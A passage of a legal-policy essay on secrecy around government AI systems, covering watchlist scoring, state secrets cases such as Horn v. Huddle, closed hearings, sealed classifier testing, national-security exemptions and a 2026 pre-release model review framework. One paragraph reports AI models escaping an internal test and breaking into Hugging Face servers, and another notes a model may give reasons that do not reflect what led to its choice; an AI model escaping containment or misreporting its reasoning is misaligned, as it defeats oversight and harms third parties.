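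Human selection already produced many errors. An audit that Alsup cited found that the main database was growing by more than 20,000 records a month in about 2007, and that 45 percent of the records travelers had complained about were inaccurate, incomplete, out of date or wrongly included. A program that scores a whole country can add thousands of names in a single run and run again the following week. Fikre's case would be harder to resolve if such a program chose the names, because a promise not to relist someone on current information offers little protection if new data changes the score.

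A system's scale might help plaintiffs prove one part of standing. If an agency admitted that it scored every phone on an American network, any customer could show that it had scored hers. Wikimedia made a similar argument from the volume of its traffic. But to claim damages under *TransUnion*, the customer would probably still have to prove that somebody had acted on the score.

Commercial data makes the selection even harder to detect. Phone apps and websites collect people's locations and browsing, and data brokers sell the records to companies and governments. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Intelligence agencies have argued that they can buy similar data without one. A report for the director of national intelligence, declassified in 2023, warned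 that such data can reveal intimate details about nearly anyone. In documents that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought some Americans' internet records.

Agencies that bought records in bulk once had more material than their analysts could read. A language model can read messages, posts and browsing histories, match them with a location trail, and draft a profile of each person who fits a description. Nobody outside the government knows how far American agencies have gone in doing this to Americans, but the practice would be close to the mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to allow. The model can also write a reason for choosing each person. That reason looks more like an articulable fact than a SKYNET score does, but it may not describe what led the model to choose the person.

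Someone who suspected that a secret system had singled her out might prove that an app had recorded her location, that a broker had sold the data, and that an agency was a customer, but she could not prove that the agency's model had picked her out. Prosecutors who use foreign intelligence surveillance against defendants generally have to notify them, which has given some people proof of surveillance that they could never have found themselves. No similar federal statute requires notice when evidence derives from data the government bought.

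### Why the government won't tell anyone

The government's main argument is that it cannot tell innocent people they are not on a list without alerting the guilty people who are. If it answered only those who were not listed, anyone refused an answer could infer that they were listed, so it has to refuse everyone. The Supreme Court made a version of this argument in *Clapper*. Alsup accepted it for people whom the government has not yet acted against, because he thought advance notice would help terrorists plan attacks.

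AI strengthens the argument for secrecy in one respect. An armed group could have 20 of its members ask whether a program has flagged them. If it had flagged eight, the group could compare them with the other 12, work out which habits raise the score, and tell everyone to drop them. The method behind a list made by people is harder to work out, because officials may have listed each person for a different reason.

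There are good replies, though not all of them apply to every list. A traveler the government has kept off a plane has already learned most of the secret. The government partly accepts this. Since 2015 it has told Americans who complain about being refused boarding whether they are on the no-fly list. The case papers in FAS's *Gulet Mohamed v. Eric H. Holder* include the notice announcing this procedure. Some of the plaintiffs in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019) learned their status this way, and the Ninth Circuit still ruled against them, so confirming a listing evidently did not prevent the government from defending it.

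Kareem has presumably changed his habits too after surviving five strikes, but his case is harder for a court. Confirming his status would have told him whether the danger came from the US or the Syrian government, and a real target could use that information. Alsup's rule that a person must wait until the government acts makes sense for a missed flight, but a person on a kill list could be killed by the action that would entitle him to a hearing.

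The strongest reply to the government's argument about warning real targets is that a judge can check a decision without telling the target. Anwar al-Aulaqi's father sued in 2010 to stop the government from killing his son. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, but asked why officials needed a judge's approval to put an American overseas under surveillance but not to kill him. The surveillance court reviews those requests in secret, without telling the target. A judge reviewing a proposed strike in the same way could ask how much of the case against the person rested on a score, and whether anyone had considered that he might be a journalist. The person still could not answer the evidence, and the review might be too slow if he were about to move.

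## Keeping a case alive without exposing the secret

Instead of publishing the secret or dismissing the suit, a judge facing a claim of the state secrets privilege can separate open evidence from secret evidence, read the secret evidence privately, bring in lawyers or experts with security clearances, or replace a document with a summary. The lawyers and judges in *Horn v. Huddle*, a drug agent's suit over alleged wiretapping, argued over most of these options for 15 years.

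### The drug agent's telephone call

Richard Horn headed the Drug Enforcement Administration's office in Burma in 1992 and 1993. He quarreled with Franklin Huddle, the State Department's top official there, and with the CIA's station chief. *The Coffee Table with Ears* (Santos, 2010) recounts that Horn came home from a trip to find that the embassy had replaced his coffee table. On August 12, 1993, he complained to a colleague by phone from his home that Huddle was trying to force him out. The next day Huddle sent Washington a cable quoting the call, with ellipses. Horn sued both men in 1994.

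In 2000 the government claimed the privilege over parts of two inspectors general's reports on Horn's complaint. Horn asked Judge Royce Lamberth to borrow the procedures that criminal courts use for classified evidence. Lamberth refused, reasoning that the privilege would no longer be absolute if he used them, and dismissed the suit in 2004. The public docket listed the case only as "SEALED v. SEALED", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SEALED v. SEALED*.

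### Separating the open evidence and testing the defense

The D.C. Circuit's *In re Sealed Case* (2007) revived the claim against Huddle. The judges agreed that the privilege covered the withheld passages and that Horn had no usable evidence against the station chief, whose identity was supposedly still secret. But against Huddle, Horn had the declassified part of the cable and statements from embassy staff. Huddle said he had heard about the call from another agent, Bruce Stubbs. Stubbs told investigators that he had been traveling and had told Huddle nothing. A jury could infer a wiretap from this evidence. The CIA's director had also sworn that some of the documents could be released without risk to national security.

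Separation worked for Horn because he had to prove only that someone had listened to his call, not how they did it. The court contrasted his case with *Bareford*, where any trial would have been about the Phalanx gun's classified defects. A suit over a secret detector is closer to *Bareford*, unless the plaintiff can build the case on a commercial version of it.

The court also held that when a defendant might have a secret defense, a judge may dismiss the suit only after reading the privileged record and finding that the defense is valid, meaning strong enough to win. The judges reasoned that if a plausible defense were enough, nearly every successful claim of the privilege would end the case. Judge Stearns later cited this rule when he dismissed *White v. Raytheon*.

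Judge Janice Rogers Brown objected in dissent that a defendant with several good but uncertain secret defenses would lose all of them, leaving the jury with "only a parody of the real facts". The majority answered that the government could pay the damages an employee owed if its claim of privilege harmed the employee's defense. That is a good answer for officials, and the government could agree to do the same for a contractor. Without such an agreement, a software company could lose a suit it should have won, so Brown's objection is stronger in a case like *White* than in Horn's.

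### Reading the documents

Private review by a judge is the least intrusive of these measures, and the government still resists it. In Gulet Mohamed's no-fly suit, Judge Trenga ordered the government on August 6, 2014 to give the court, for private review, all the documents and testimony it considered state secrets. Government lawyers replied that this was "not appropriate" because their declarations already described the harm disclosure would cause, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In September, Trenga wrote that judges have a heightened duty to look behind such declarations when officials secretly deprive citizens of basic liberties. After reading the documents, he refused to dismiss the suit.

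*What Judges Say and Do in Deciding National Security Cases* (Trenga, 2018) describes interviews with 31 federal judges, 14 of whom had handled a state secrets claim. Those with the most national security experience were often the most willing to question the government. One said that the government narrows its claim about half the time when a judge pushes back. Another said that officials often want to hide how they learned a fact rather than the fact itself, which may be all the parties need. Some less experienced judges felt unqualified to second-guess officials. Trenga chose the judges himself, so the proportions mean little, but their reasons are informative.

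A judge who reviews secret evidence privately still depends on the government for a complete and current file. Lamberth had privately reviewed the inspectors general's reports, but they predated the most important fact, which was that the CIA had lifted the station chief's cover in 2002. Government lawyers let Lamberth and the appeals court keep treating the station chief's identity as secret, and revealed the change only in January 2008. A year later Lamberth found that the government had committed fraud on the court, and he reinstated the claim against the station chief. Horn's lawyers could have challenged the claim of secrecy earlier if someone had told them what it was based on.

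### Lawyers with clearances

The CIA claimed the privilege again in 2009, and this time Lamberth rejected the claim as too broad. The CIA director's public and classified declarations conflicted on an important point. The government also wanted to stop Horn from arguing that anyone had used American eavesdropping equipment on him, even though bugged furniture is on public display at the International Spy Museum in Washington.

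On August 26, 2009, in *Horn v. Huddle*, Judge Lamberth ordered the government to give the lawyers on both sides access to classified information that their clients already knew. The lawyers had passed background checks, but the government said they had no "need to know". Lamberth held that a judge can decide that question in a lawsuit. Each side would tell him in a sealed filing what it wanted to use, the government would respond, and he would give each lawyer a list of forbidden subjects. He argued that this was safer than an ordinary trial, because lawyers who don't know what is secret are likely to bring it out by accident while questioning a witness.

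The government appealed, then agreed to pay Horn $3 million. Horn's lawyer promised not to oppose a request to vacate the August ruling, and Lamberth vacated it in March 2010. The D.C. Circuit therefore never decided whether Lamberth had the power he claimed, and no other judge has to follow his ruling. Whistleblower Network News' *Judge approves $3 million settlement of CIA deception case* (2010) reports that Lamberth also asked the attorney general whether the Justice Department would notify Congress of the wrongdoing revealed in the sealed file, as the department's new policy on the privilege seemed to require.

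Other attempts have gone worse for plaintiffs. In the suit by the Al-Haramain charity, Judge Vaughn Walker ordered the government to process clearances for its lawyers. Officials found the lawyers eligible but then said they had no need to know, according to emptywheel's *The Royce Lamberth Vaughn Walker Golf Match* (2009). Walker ruled for the charity in 2010 on public evidence, but an appeals court reversed him because the government was immune. The Fourth Circuit has said that *Reynolds* rules out cleared lawyers altogether. Trenga cites a Second Circuit case in which the judges barred a plaintiff from using her own classified complaint.

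One reason judges give for denying lawyers access is that loyalty to a client may weaken a promise of secrecy. The worry is legitimate, but defense lawyers in terrorism and espionage trials make the same promise. A better objection is that officials would lose control over who holds the secret if a judge could order access whenever it would help. Lamberth's order avoided much of this problem by covering only what the clients already knew. Barakat knows nothing classified about Maven, so his lawyers would be asking for secrets their client doesn't already know, which Horn's lawyers did not get.

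### Summaries, agreed facts and experts

The procedures Horn wanted come from the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which applies to criminal trials. A defendant must say in advance what classified information he plans to use, and the judge decides in a closed hearing whether it is relevant. The government may then offer an unclassified summary, or a statement admitting the facts the classified information would tend to prove. The judge accepts the substitute if it leaves the defendant substantially as able to defend himself as the original information would. If it doesn't and the government still refuses to disclose the information, the judge can dismiss the charges.

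A civil judge can ask for similar substitutes but has less leverage, because the government usually wants the case dismissed. Substitutes also require a fact that officials can safely admit. Officials could have told Horn in a summary that someone had recorded his call, without describing the microphone. They could not have done the same for Bilal Abdul Kareem, because the secret was whether he was on a kill list.

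Federal Rule of Evidence 706 allows a court to appoint its own expert when a dispute is too technical for the judge. In *Hepting v. AT&T* (2006), a suit accusing the telephone company of helping the NSA spy on its customers, Judge Walker considered appointing an expert to advise him on whether particular disclosures would endanger national security. Congress later gave the telephone companies immunity, which ended the suit.

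Closed trials are possible too. In *Loral v. McDonnell Douglas* (1977), the Second Circuit approved a judge's decision to send a contract dispute between two defense companies to a magistrate judge for confidential proceedings without a jury. This is a promising model for disputes between an AI contractor and its supplier, because people on both sides may already have security clearances. An injured outsider would be much less likely to be allowed into the proceedings.

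### Britain's closed hearings

Britain lets the government use secret evidence in a closed material procedure, where a judge hears the evidence without the other party or that party's lawyers. A special advocate, a security-cleared barrister, represents the excluded party's interests and can challenge the evidence or argue that more of it should be open. After seeing the secret material, the special advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that party without permission.

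The British Parliament created a closed procedure for deportation cases in 1997. Former Guantánamo detainees later sued the British government for complicity in their mistreatment, and ministers settled in 2010. The Supreme Court held in *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011) that judges could not create a closed procedure for such suits on their own. Parliament then authorized one in the Justice and Security Act 2013. The judge must find that it would serve the fair and effective administration of justice, and must consider giving the excluded party a summary. If the government refuses to disclose something the judge thinks it should, the judge can bar it from relying on the material or order it to make concessions.

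The government and other parties applied for the procedure about 50 times in its first five years, and judges seem to have refused it rarely. In a 2022 report on that period, Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, broadly supported the procedure but recommended better support for special advocates. The advocates had complained of poor resources and limited access to earlier secret judgments, and for years they have said that they have no practical way to call their own experts. The lack of experts would be serious in a dispute over AI, because a barrister who reads a detector's test report may not notice that the engineers removed the night images.

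The main objection to closed hearings is that a person can lose without learning why. Kareem, for example, might have explained an incriminating journey in one sentence, but his special advocate could not have asked him about it. The British reply is that a judge at least decides who was right. A closed hearing would have been an improvement for Kareem, whose case ended without a decision on that question. It could have been worse for Rahinah Ibrahim, who won on open evidence, because the government could have answered her with evidence she never saw. An American version would be fairest if judges could use it only when they would otherwise have to dismiss the case.

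### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows that American judges can handle secret cases for years. Seven of the judges Trenga interviewed had served on it, and Lamberth was once its chief judge. The court usually hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has been able to call on cleared outside lawyers and technical experts, partly in response to criticism of the one-sided hearings.

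The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's record supports both sides of the argument over secret judicial review. In 2011 Judge John Bates, who had dismissed the al-Aulaqi suit a year earlier, ruled in secret that an NSA program was unlawfully collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. He complained that the government had substantially misdescribed a major program for the third time in under three years. But Bates learned of the problem because the government told him. The public learned of his ruling in 2013, after Snowden's leaks. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, October 2026) accused the Trump administration of breaking the law to conceal a more recent rebuke from the court.

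### What this could settle in a dispute over AI

Some of these methods work better for software than for a spy's testimony, because an expert can run a program again. For example, a pilot's family might sue after an AI classifier labeled the pilot's plane hostile and an air-defense crew shot it down. The judge could appoint an expert with a security clearance, who would work on a government computer and report only the answers to questions the judge had approved.

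| Question | Method | What the family learns | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the classifier meet its contract? | A sealed test against the secret specification | Yes or no | The Pentagon did not keep that version |
| How far did it miss the limit? | A stated range | "Five to twenty times the permitted rate" | The real ratio is close to one, so the range settles nothing |
| Did it label this plane hostile? | Replaying that day's sensor data | Yes or no | The data is gone, or the answer reveals a weakness |
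| Did the company hide a known fault? | The judge reads its reports to the Army | An agreed statement of fact | The warnings were oral |
| Should the Army have accepted the error rate? | None of these | Nothing | It is a policy choice |

Suppose the contract allowed false alerts on 0.1 percent of harmless objects, and the expert ran 50,000 such objects through the classifier. A system that just met the limit would raise about 50 false alerts, and chance would rarely push the count above 70. A system twice as bad would raise about 100. The expert could then report a failure without disclosing the limit or the count. A fair test should use objects and any jamming similar to what the crew faced that day. The family's own expert could propose test conditions, perhaps after studying a commercial version of the system, without seeing the results.

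Yes-or-no answers can expose a secret if there are enough of them. If a secret alert threshold lies between 0 and 100, seven well-chosen questions can locate it to within one point, because each answer halves the remaining range. The judge should therefore fix the questions before the test and refuse follow-ups that narrow down a number. Even one answer can reveal too much, such as the answer about countermeasures that the families sought in *Bentzlin*. A verdict on whether the system met its contract reveals less, because a system can fail its specification for many reasons.

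A sealed test also needs an expert whom both sides trust. People who understand military AI and hold clearances often work for the Pentagon or its suppliers, and the government could block a more independent candidate by denying that the person has a need to know. The judge could let each side object to names on a shortlist, but the list could include only people the government is willing to clear.

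### The State Secrets Protection Act

The executive's control over clearances would matter less if the government were penalized for refusing to cooperate. Senators Edward Kennedy, Arlen Specter and Patrick Leahy proposed such a penalty in the State Secrets Protection Act of 2008. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their bill would have required the government to let the judge review all the evidence it claimed was privileged. If the government refused to do so, or to provide an unprivileged substitute the judge had ordered, the judge would decide the disputed point against it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report, this would make judges examine the evidence itself instead of relying on affidavits. Several Republican members objected that the existing balance was right, and the bill never became law.

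The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Overturns Dismissal of “State Secrets” Case* notes that the American Bar Association urged courts in 2007, whenever possible, to avoid dismissing civil suits solely because of the privilege. House members introduced their own version of the bill in February 2009, the same week the Obama administration stood by its predecessor's privilege claim in *Jeppesen*. Virginia Sloan of the Constitution Project (2009), a legal advocacy group, called for quick passage, and the House Judiciary Committee approved the bill that November. It would have allowed the government to withhold evidence only if disclosure was reasonably likely to cause significant harm to national defense or diplomatic relations, a stricter test than the "reasonable danger" in *Reynolds*. The full House never voted on it. The Justice Department had adopted its own limits two months before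 the committee acted, which may have made legislation seem less urgent.

Alan Morrison, a law professor at George Washington University, suggested a different remedy, which Santos describes. The government could keep its secret, but if it had no other ground for dismissal, the Court of Federal Claims would set the plaintiff's damages. This would avoid years of argument about documents. But it would make the government pay some people who had not been wronged, and it could not give a watchlisted traveler the correction she wanted.

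Representative Jerrold Nadler reintroduced the House bill in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' *State Secrets Protection Act Introduced in House* says the bill would have required judges to assess each claim independently and to consider whether an unprivileged substitute was feasible. Nadler appears to have introduced the latest version in 2016, again without a vote. None of the versions mentions AI, but a duty to consider substitutes could cover a sealed test or a stated range. Under such a duty, the judge in *White* would have had to ask whether either could replace the Patriot's secret error rates before dismissing the widow's suit.

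## Regulators and the national-security exemptions

In *White v. Raytheon*, the judge in the widow's suit could order the company and the Army to produce evidence until the Army secretary claimed the privilege. A regulator can demand records only where a law gives it that power. If the law has a national-security exemption, the regulator has no authority over a defense system, so officials receive no demand for records that they would need to refuse.

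A claim of state secrets privilege is recorded in court. An agency that relies on an exemption doesn't have to tell anyone that the system exists or create the test reports and risk assessments that the law requires of everyone else. An exemption also covers a whole category of systems, including those whose disclosure would harm nobody. But legislators can narrow an exemption by amending the law, whereas the privilege may be partly constitutional and so harder for them to limit.

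### The European exemptions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that sell AI systems and organizations that use them. Article 2(3) excludes systems that are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. A private contractor therefore gets the same exemption as an army, whether or not the software has been modified.

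The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the act, and a military system becomes subject to it if someone later uses it for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily. An army that uses a civilian product for defense is exempt for that use.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a country need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities will comply with international law, including human rights law. The article excludes defense entirely, stating that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The United States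 signed the treaty but does not appear to have ratified it.

### Phone companies and the EU Court of Justice

The EU's highest court has already rejected governments' broad reading of national security. British ministers had ordered phone companies to hand bulk records of customers' communications to the intelligence agencies. When the campaign group Privacy International sued, Britain and other governments pointed out that the EU treaty leaves national security to each member state. In October 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that a national-security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". EU privacy law governs what companies do when a state makes them process data, but it does not apply when the state collects the data itself and puts no duty on companies.

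The Court's ruling is a weak basis for arguing that a private supplier of military AI must stay under the AI Act too. The Court relied on the wording of a privacy directive that regulated phone companies and excluded only the activities of the state. It distinguished a 2006 case about airlines' passenger data because the older directive in that case excluded security-related processing regardless of who did it. The AI Act's phrase "regardless of the type of entity" resembles that older wording, and the drafters probably chose it for this reason.

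The rulings still limit the exemption. The Court defines national security narrowly, as covering threats such as terrorism that could seriously destabilize a country, and distinguishes it from ordinary crime. A government that called its protest policing "national security" to avoid the AI Act would have trouble defending the label.

The exemption is also limited because systems outside the AI Act can still be subject to other EU law. On the same day as the British ruling, the Court decided *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned French rules requiring phone companies to run automated analysis of their customers' traffic to detect terrorists. The Court allowed such analysis only during a serious threat to national security and with review by a court or an independent body. A person must also recheck each match before anyone acts against the customer. These would be substantial duties for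 a system like SKYNET.

### American agencies and the public inventories

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, sets the main rules on US federal agencies' use of AI. Its current memorandum appears to be M-25-21, which replaced a Biden-era version in April 2025. For "high-impact" uses, which significantly affect people's rights or safety, an agency must test the system, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

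The memorandum does not cover AI that is a component of a "national security system". A federal information-security statute defines that term to include systems used for intelligence, for commanding forces or in weapons, and those critical to military missions, except routine business software such as payroll. The definition also covers any system that agencies protect at all times under the rules for classified information, so even routine administrative software counts if it runs on a classified network.

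The inventory rule has a wider exemption. Agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to take part. A Veterans Affairs hospital must list a program that reads X-rays, while a military hospital can use the same program without listing it, so secrecy can't explain the difference.

### The 2024 memorandum

President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 and its accompanying framework were meant to supply rules for the systems that the budget office's memorandum leaves out. The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to remove human control from the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. It also barred them from relying on AI estimates of civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight.

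For high-impact uses, the framework required tests in realistic conditions, an independent evaluation, a written assessment of risks and benefits, and continued monitoring. If it had applied in 2019, the Pentagon would have had to test Maven's detector under conditions like those at Barisha. Agency heads and their chief AI officers were responsible for compliance, and no outside body could enforce the requirements.

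It is unclear how much of this still binds agencies. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order and told officials to review everything done under it, including the memorandum. The Pentagon also has a directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But a department can rewrite its own directive, and a president can replace a national security memorandum with one that stays classified, so outsiders could be citing a rule that agencies stopped following months ago.

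### State laws

States cannot directly regulate how the federal government operates, so their AI laws matter mostly for the companies that supply it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

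For published documents, SB 53 has a redaction rule instead of an exemption. A company may black out passages to protect national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is close to how the privilege is supposed to work, because the duty still applies, the record exists, and only the sensitive part is hidden.

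Colorado's AI act of 2024, which lawmakers have since rewritten, exempted work under Defense Department contracts unless the system helped make decisions about jobs or housing. Texas restricts AI use by state and local agencies but not by federal ones. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

### One model, two customers

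Suppose a company trains one image model and sells it in two products. Hospitals use the first to find fractures in X-rays, and the Pentagon installs the second on a classified network to find vehicles in drone video.

| Duty | Hospital product | Classified product |
|---|---|---|
| Report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Yes | No, it isn't a medical device |
| Budget office's safeguards | Yes, in a Veterans Affairs hospital | No |
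| Public inventory | Yes, in a Veterans Affairs hospital | No |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Yes, in an EU hospital, once they take effect | No |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, if the company sells the model itself in the EU | Perhaps, for the model but not for its military use |
| Duties in the contract | Whatever the hospital negotiated | Whatever the Pentagon negotiated |

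EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, with those for AI in products such as medical devices delayed until August 2028. The row on general-purpose models is uncertain because Article 2(3) exempts AI "systems", while the EU has separate rules for the models those systems are built on. Those rules require technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, safety evaluations. The EU's AI Office could plausibly ask the company how it trained and tested the shared model, even though the Pentagon uses a version of it. There seems to be no ruling on this.

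Suppose an update makes the model miss objects in heavily compressed images. Analysts on the classified network notice the problem after a strike, but nobody at the hospitals has.

The FDA has no authority to ask what happened on the classified network, but it can ask whether the hospital product has the same fault. Its rules require a manufacturer to report within 30 days when information "from any source" reasonably suggests that a device has malfunctioned in a way that could cause serious injury. A battlefield report describes a different product, so it may not trigger that duty. The engineers who know about it may also hold clearances that forbid them to tell their colleagues in the medical division, a barrier created by classification rather than by the exemption.

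The company could get around this by testing the hospital product separately. If it ran 1,000 compressed X-rays of known fractures through the updated model and found 120 misses where the old version had 30, the result would concern only X-rays, and the company could report it without mentioning the Pentagon. But someone has to be allowed to suggest the test. A contract clause could require the government to pass on plain descriptions of model faults, with mission details removed.

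The public learned much more about a comparable failure in a commercial setting. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report and two independent research groups had reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). If this happened on a classified network, no regulator could demand such a report and the company could not publish one.

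### Testing models before release

The federal government examines some commercial models before their public release. The 2024 memorandum told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a larger program. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and told the NSA's director to decide which models are powerful enough to be "covered".

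The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to anyone else outside the company. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The order says that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic and gave it ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended two models worldwide. The controls ended on June 30. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer can consider the framework voluntary.

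Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no statute behind it. That may be true of a formal permit, but the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, less time than most lawsuits take, and a company that cooperates has nothing to challenge in court. The Center for American Progress's description of the arrangement seems fair, although the Center accepts in its article that acting against a dangerous model might have been legitimate.

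The tests do little for Barakat or for someone on a watchlist, because the benchmark measures whether a model can hack, not how often it mistakes a farm truck for a launcher or a journalist for a courier. The official who decides which models need review also runs the NSA, which uses AI for its own work and so has an interest in obtaining those models.

### The suit for the framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says that companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep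 private, and that the framework does not restrict open models after their release.

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works on threats to democratic government, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau in federal court in Washington. The group said it wanted only the framework, the terms, the participants and the legal authority, not the classified benchmark. It argued that an answer on the normal timetable would be useless because new models appear every few weeks.

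The government sent 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything blacked out except the names of two officials who had taken part in the correspondence. The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the government refused again. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records:

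- The framework itself, seven pages dated July 31. The government withheld it as classified, as protected by a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and as privileged.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order from May 24. The government identified this as the record on its legal authority and called it privileged.
- 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 46 pages in all. The government withheld these as classified, under the 2015 law, and under Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, because the names came from the companies' customer lists.

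Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the order created, but the index lists none. No court seems to have ruled on the exemptions yet.

The most surprising claim is that the framework is classified. In August, according to Protect Democracy, a White House official told reporters that the administration would not share something with the whole public merely because it was unclassified. The government now says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the framework later. The 2009 executive order on classification allows documents to be classified after a Freedom of Information Act request, but only one by one and at a senior official's direction. A judge could ask who classified the framework and when.

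The other grounds look weak for the framework and stronger for the partner lists. The 2015 law protects cybersecurity information that companies share with the government, so it seems a poor fit for a policy the government wrote. Privileges for internal advice are also hard to defend for a finished document that officials have shown to outside companies. A company's customer list, however, is ordinary confidential business information, and a list of who holds a powerful hacking tool would be useful to thieves.

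The suit that the Democracy Defenders Fund filed for The War Horse two weeks later is a separate one.

Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups had signed a letter asking for the White House AI framework to be published. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

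### Are the exemptions justified?

The best argument for exempting the military is that civilian rules would often be absurd there. The EU's AI Act requires many users of high-risk systems to tell people that a system is helping to make decisions about them, and an army can't send that notice to a target. The act's preamble calls international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. This argument is convincing for weapons but much less so for watchlists and intelligence analysis, which the law of war mostly doesn't cover and for which the 2024 memorandum was the closest thing to a substitute.

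Speed is another reason for the exemptions. A military may need to update a detector within days when an enemy changes its camouflage, and a civilian approval process could take months. But lawmakers can allow for urgent cases by letting an agency deploy first and complete its tests by a fixed date. M-25-21 already lets agencies waive its safeguards for particular uses if they give a written reason.

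Defenders of the exemptions also worry that adversaries could steal secrets from a regulator's files, and few regulators have staff with clearances. That is a good reason not to publish a detector's failure rates, but a weaker reason to keep them from every outsider. Access can be limited without a blanket exemption. The AI Act itself requires police to register many of their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU's database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. When several senators asked the administration about its policy on frontier models, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requested an unclassified reply "with a classified annex if necessary".

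Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 comes closer to a middle course, lifting particular duties only where national security or defense requires it. A minister can sign a certificate that an exemption is required, and a person directly affected can challenge the certificate before a tribunal. The tribunal gives ministers a lot of room, and someone who doesn't know that an agency holds data on her is unlikely to appeal. Still, the government has to say which duty it wants to avoid. An American agency, by contrast, never has to explain why it left a harmless program out of its inventory. Military hospitals' X-ray software would be an easy place to start requiring an explanation.

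## Inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and Congress

The exemptions that keep an AI system off a public inventory do not bar the agency's inspector general from examining it, and the state secrets privilege does not apply to audits or congressional hearings. Several bodies can therefore examine a classified AI system now without first proving an injury.

| Body | What it can see | Who can stop it | What it can impose |
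|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | The department's records and its contractors' | The defense secretary, who must explain to Congress | Recommendations, referrals to prosecutors |
| Inspector general of the intelligence community | Records and staff of 18 agencies, though often slowly | The director of national intelligence, who must explain to Congress | Recommendations, referrals to prosecutors |
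| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most Pentagon records, few on intelligence operations | Agencies that refuse, unless a court orders otherwise | Recommendations |
| Congressional committees | What officials hand over or a subpoena obtains | The president, by claiming executive privilege, or the committee's own majority | Laws and budget cuts |

### What an inspector general can demand

The general rule, reproduced in *IG Act* from HUD's office of inspector general, bars agency heads from stopping an inspector general's audit or investigation. The Pentagon is an exception. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* lets the defense secretary block an inquiry, access to information or a subpoena that involves sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten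 national security. A review of Maven could easily involve both operational plans and intelligence.

The secretary has to decide that blocking the inquiry is necessary for national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to notify Congress, and the secretary has another 30 to send Congress the reasons. There seems to be no public record of a secretary using this power to block an AI inquiry. These reporting requirements probably discourage secretaries from using it, since they can answer an inquiry slowly without having to explain why.

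The Pentagon inspector general can subpoena documents from a contractor and testimony from people outside the federal government, and a court can enforce the subpoena. A former Palantir engineer could therefore have to answer an inspector general's questions about Barisha, even though the privilege would probably keep the engineer from testifying in a suit by Barakat.

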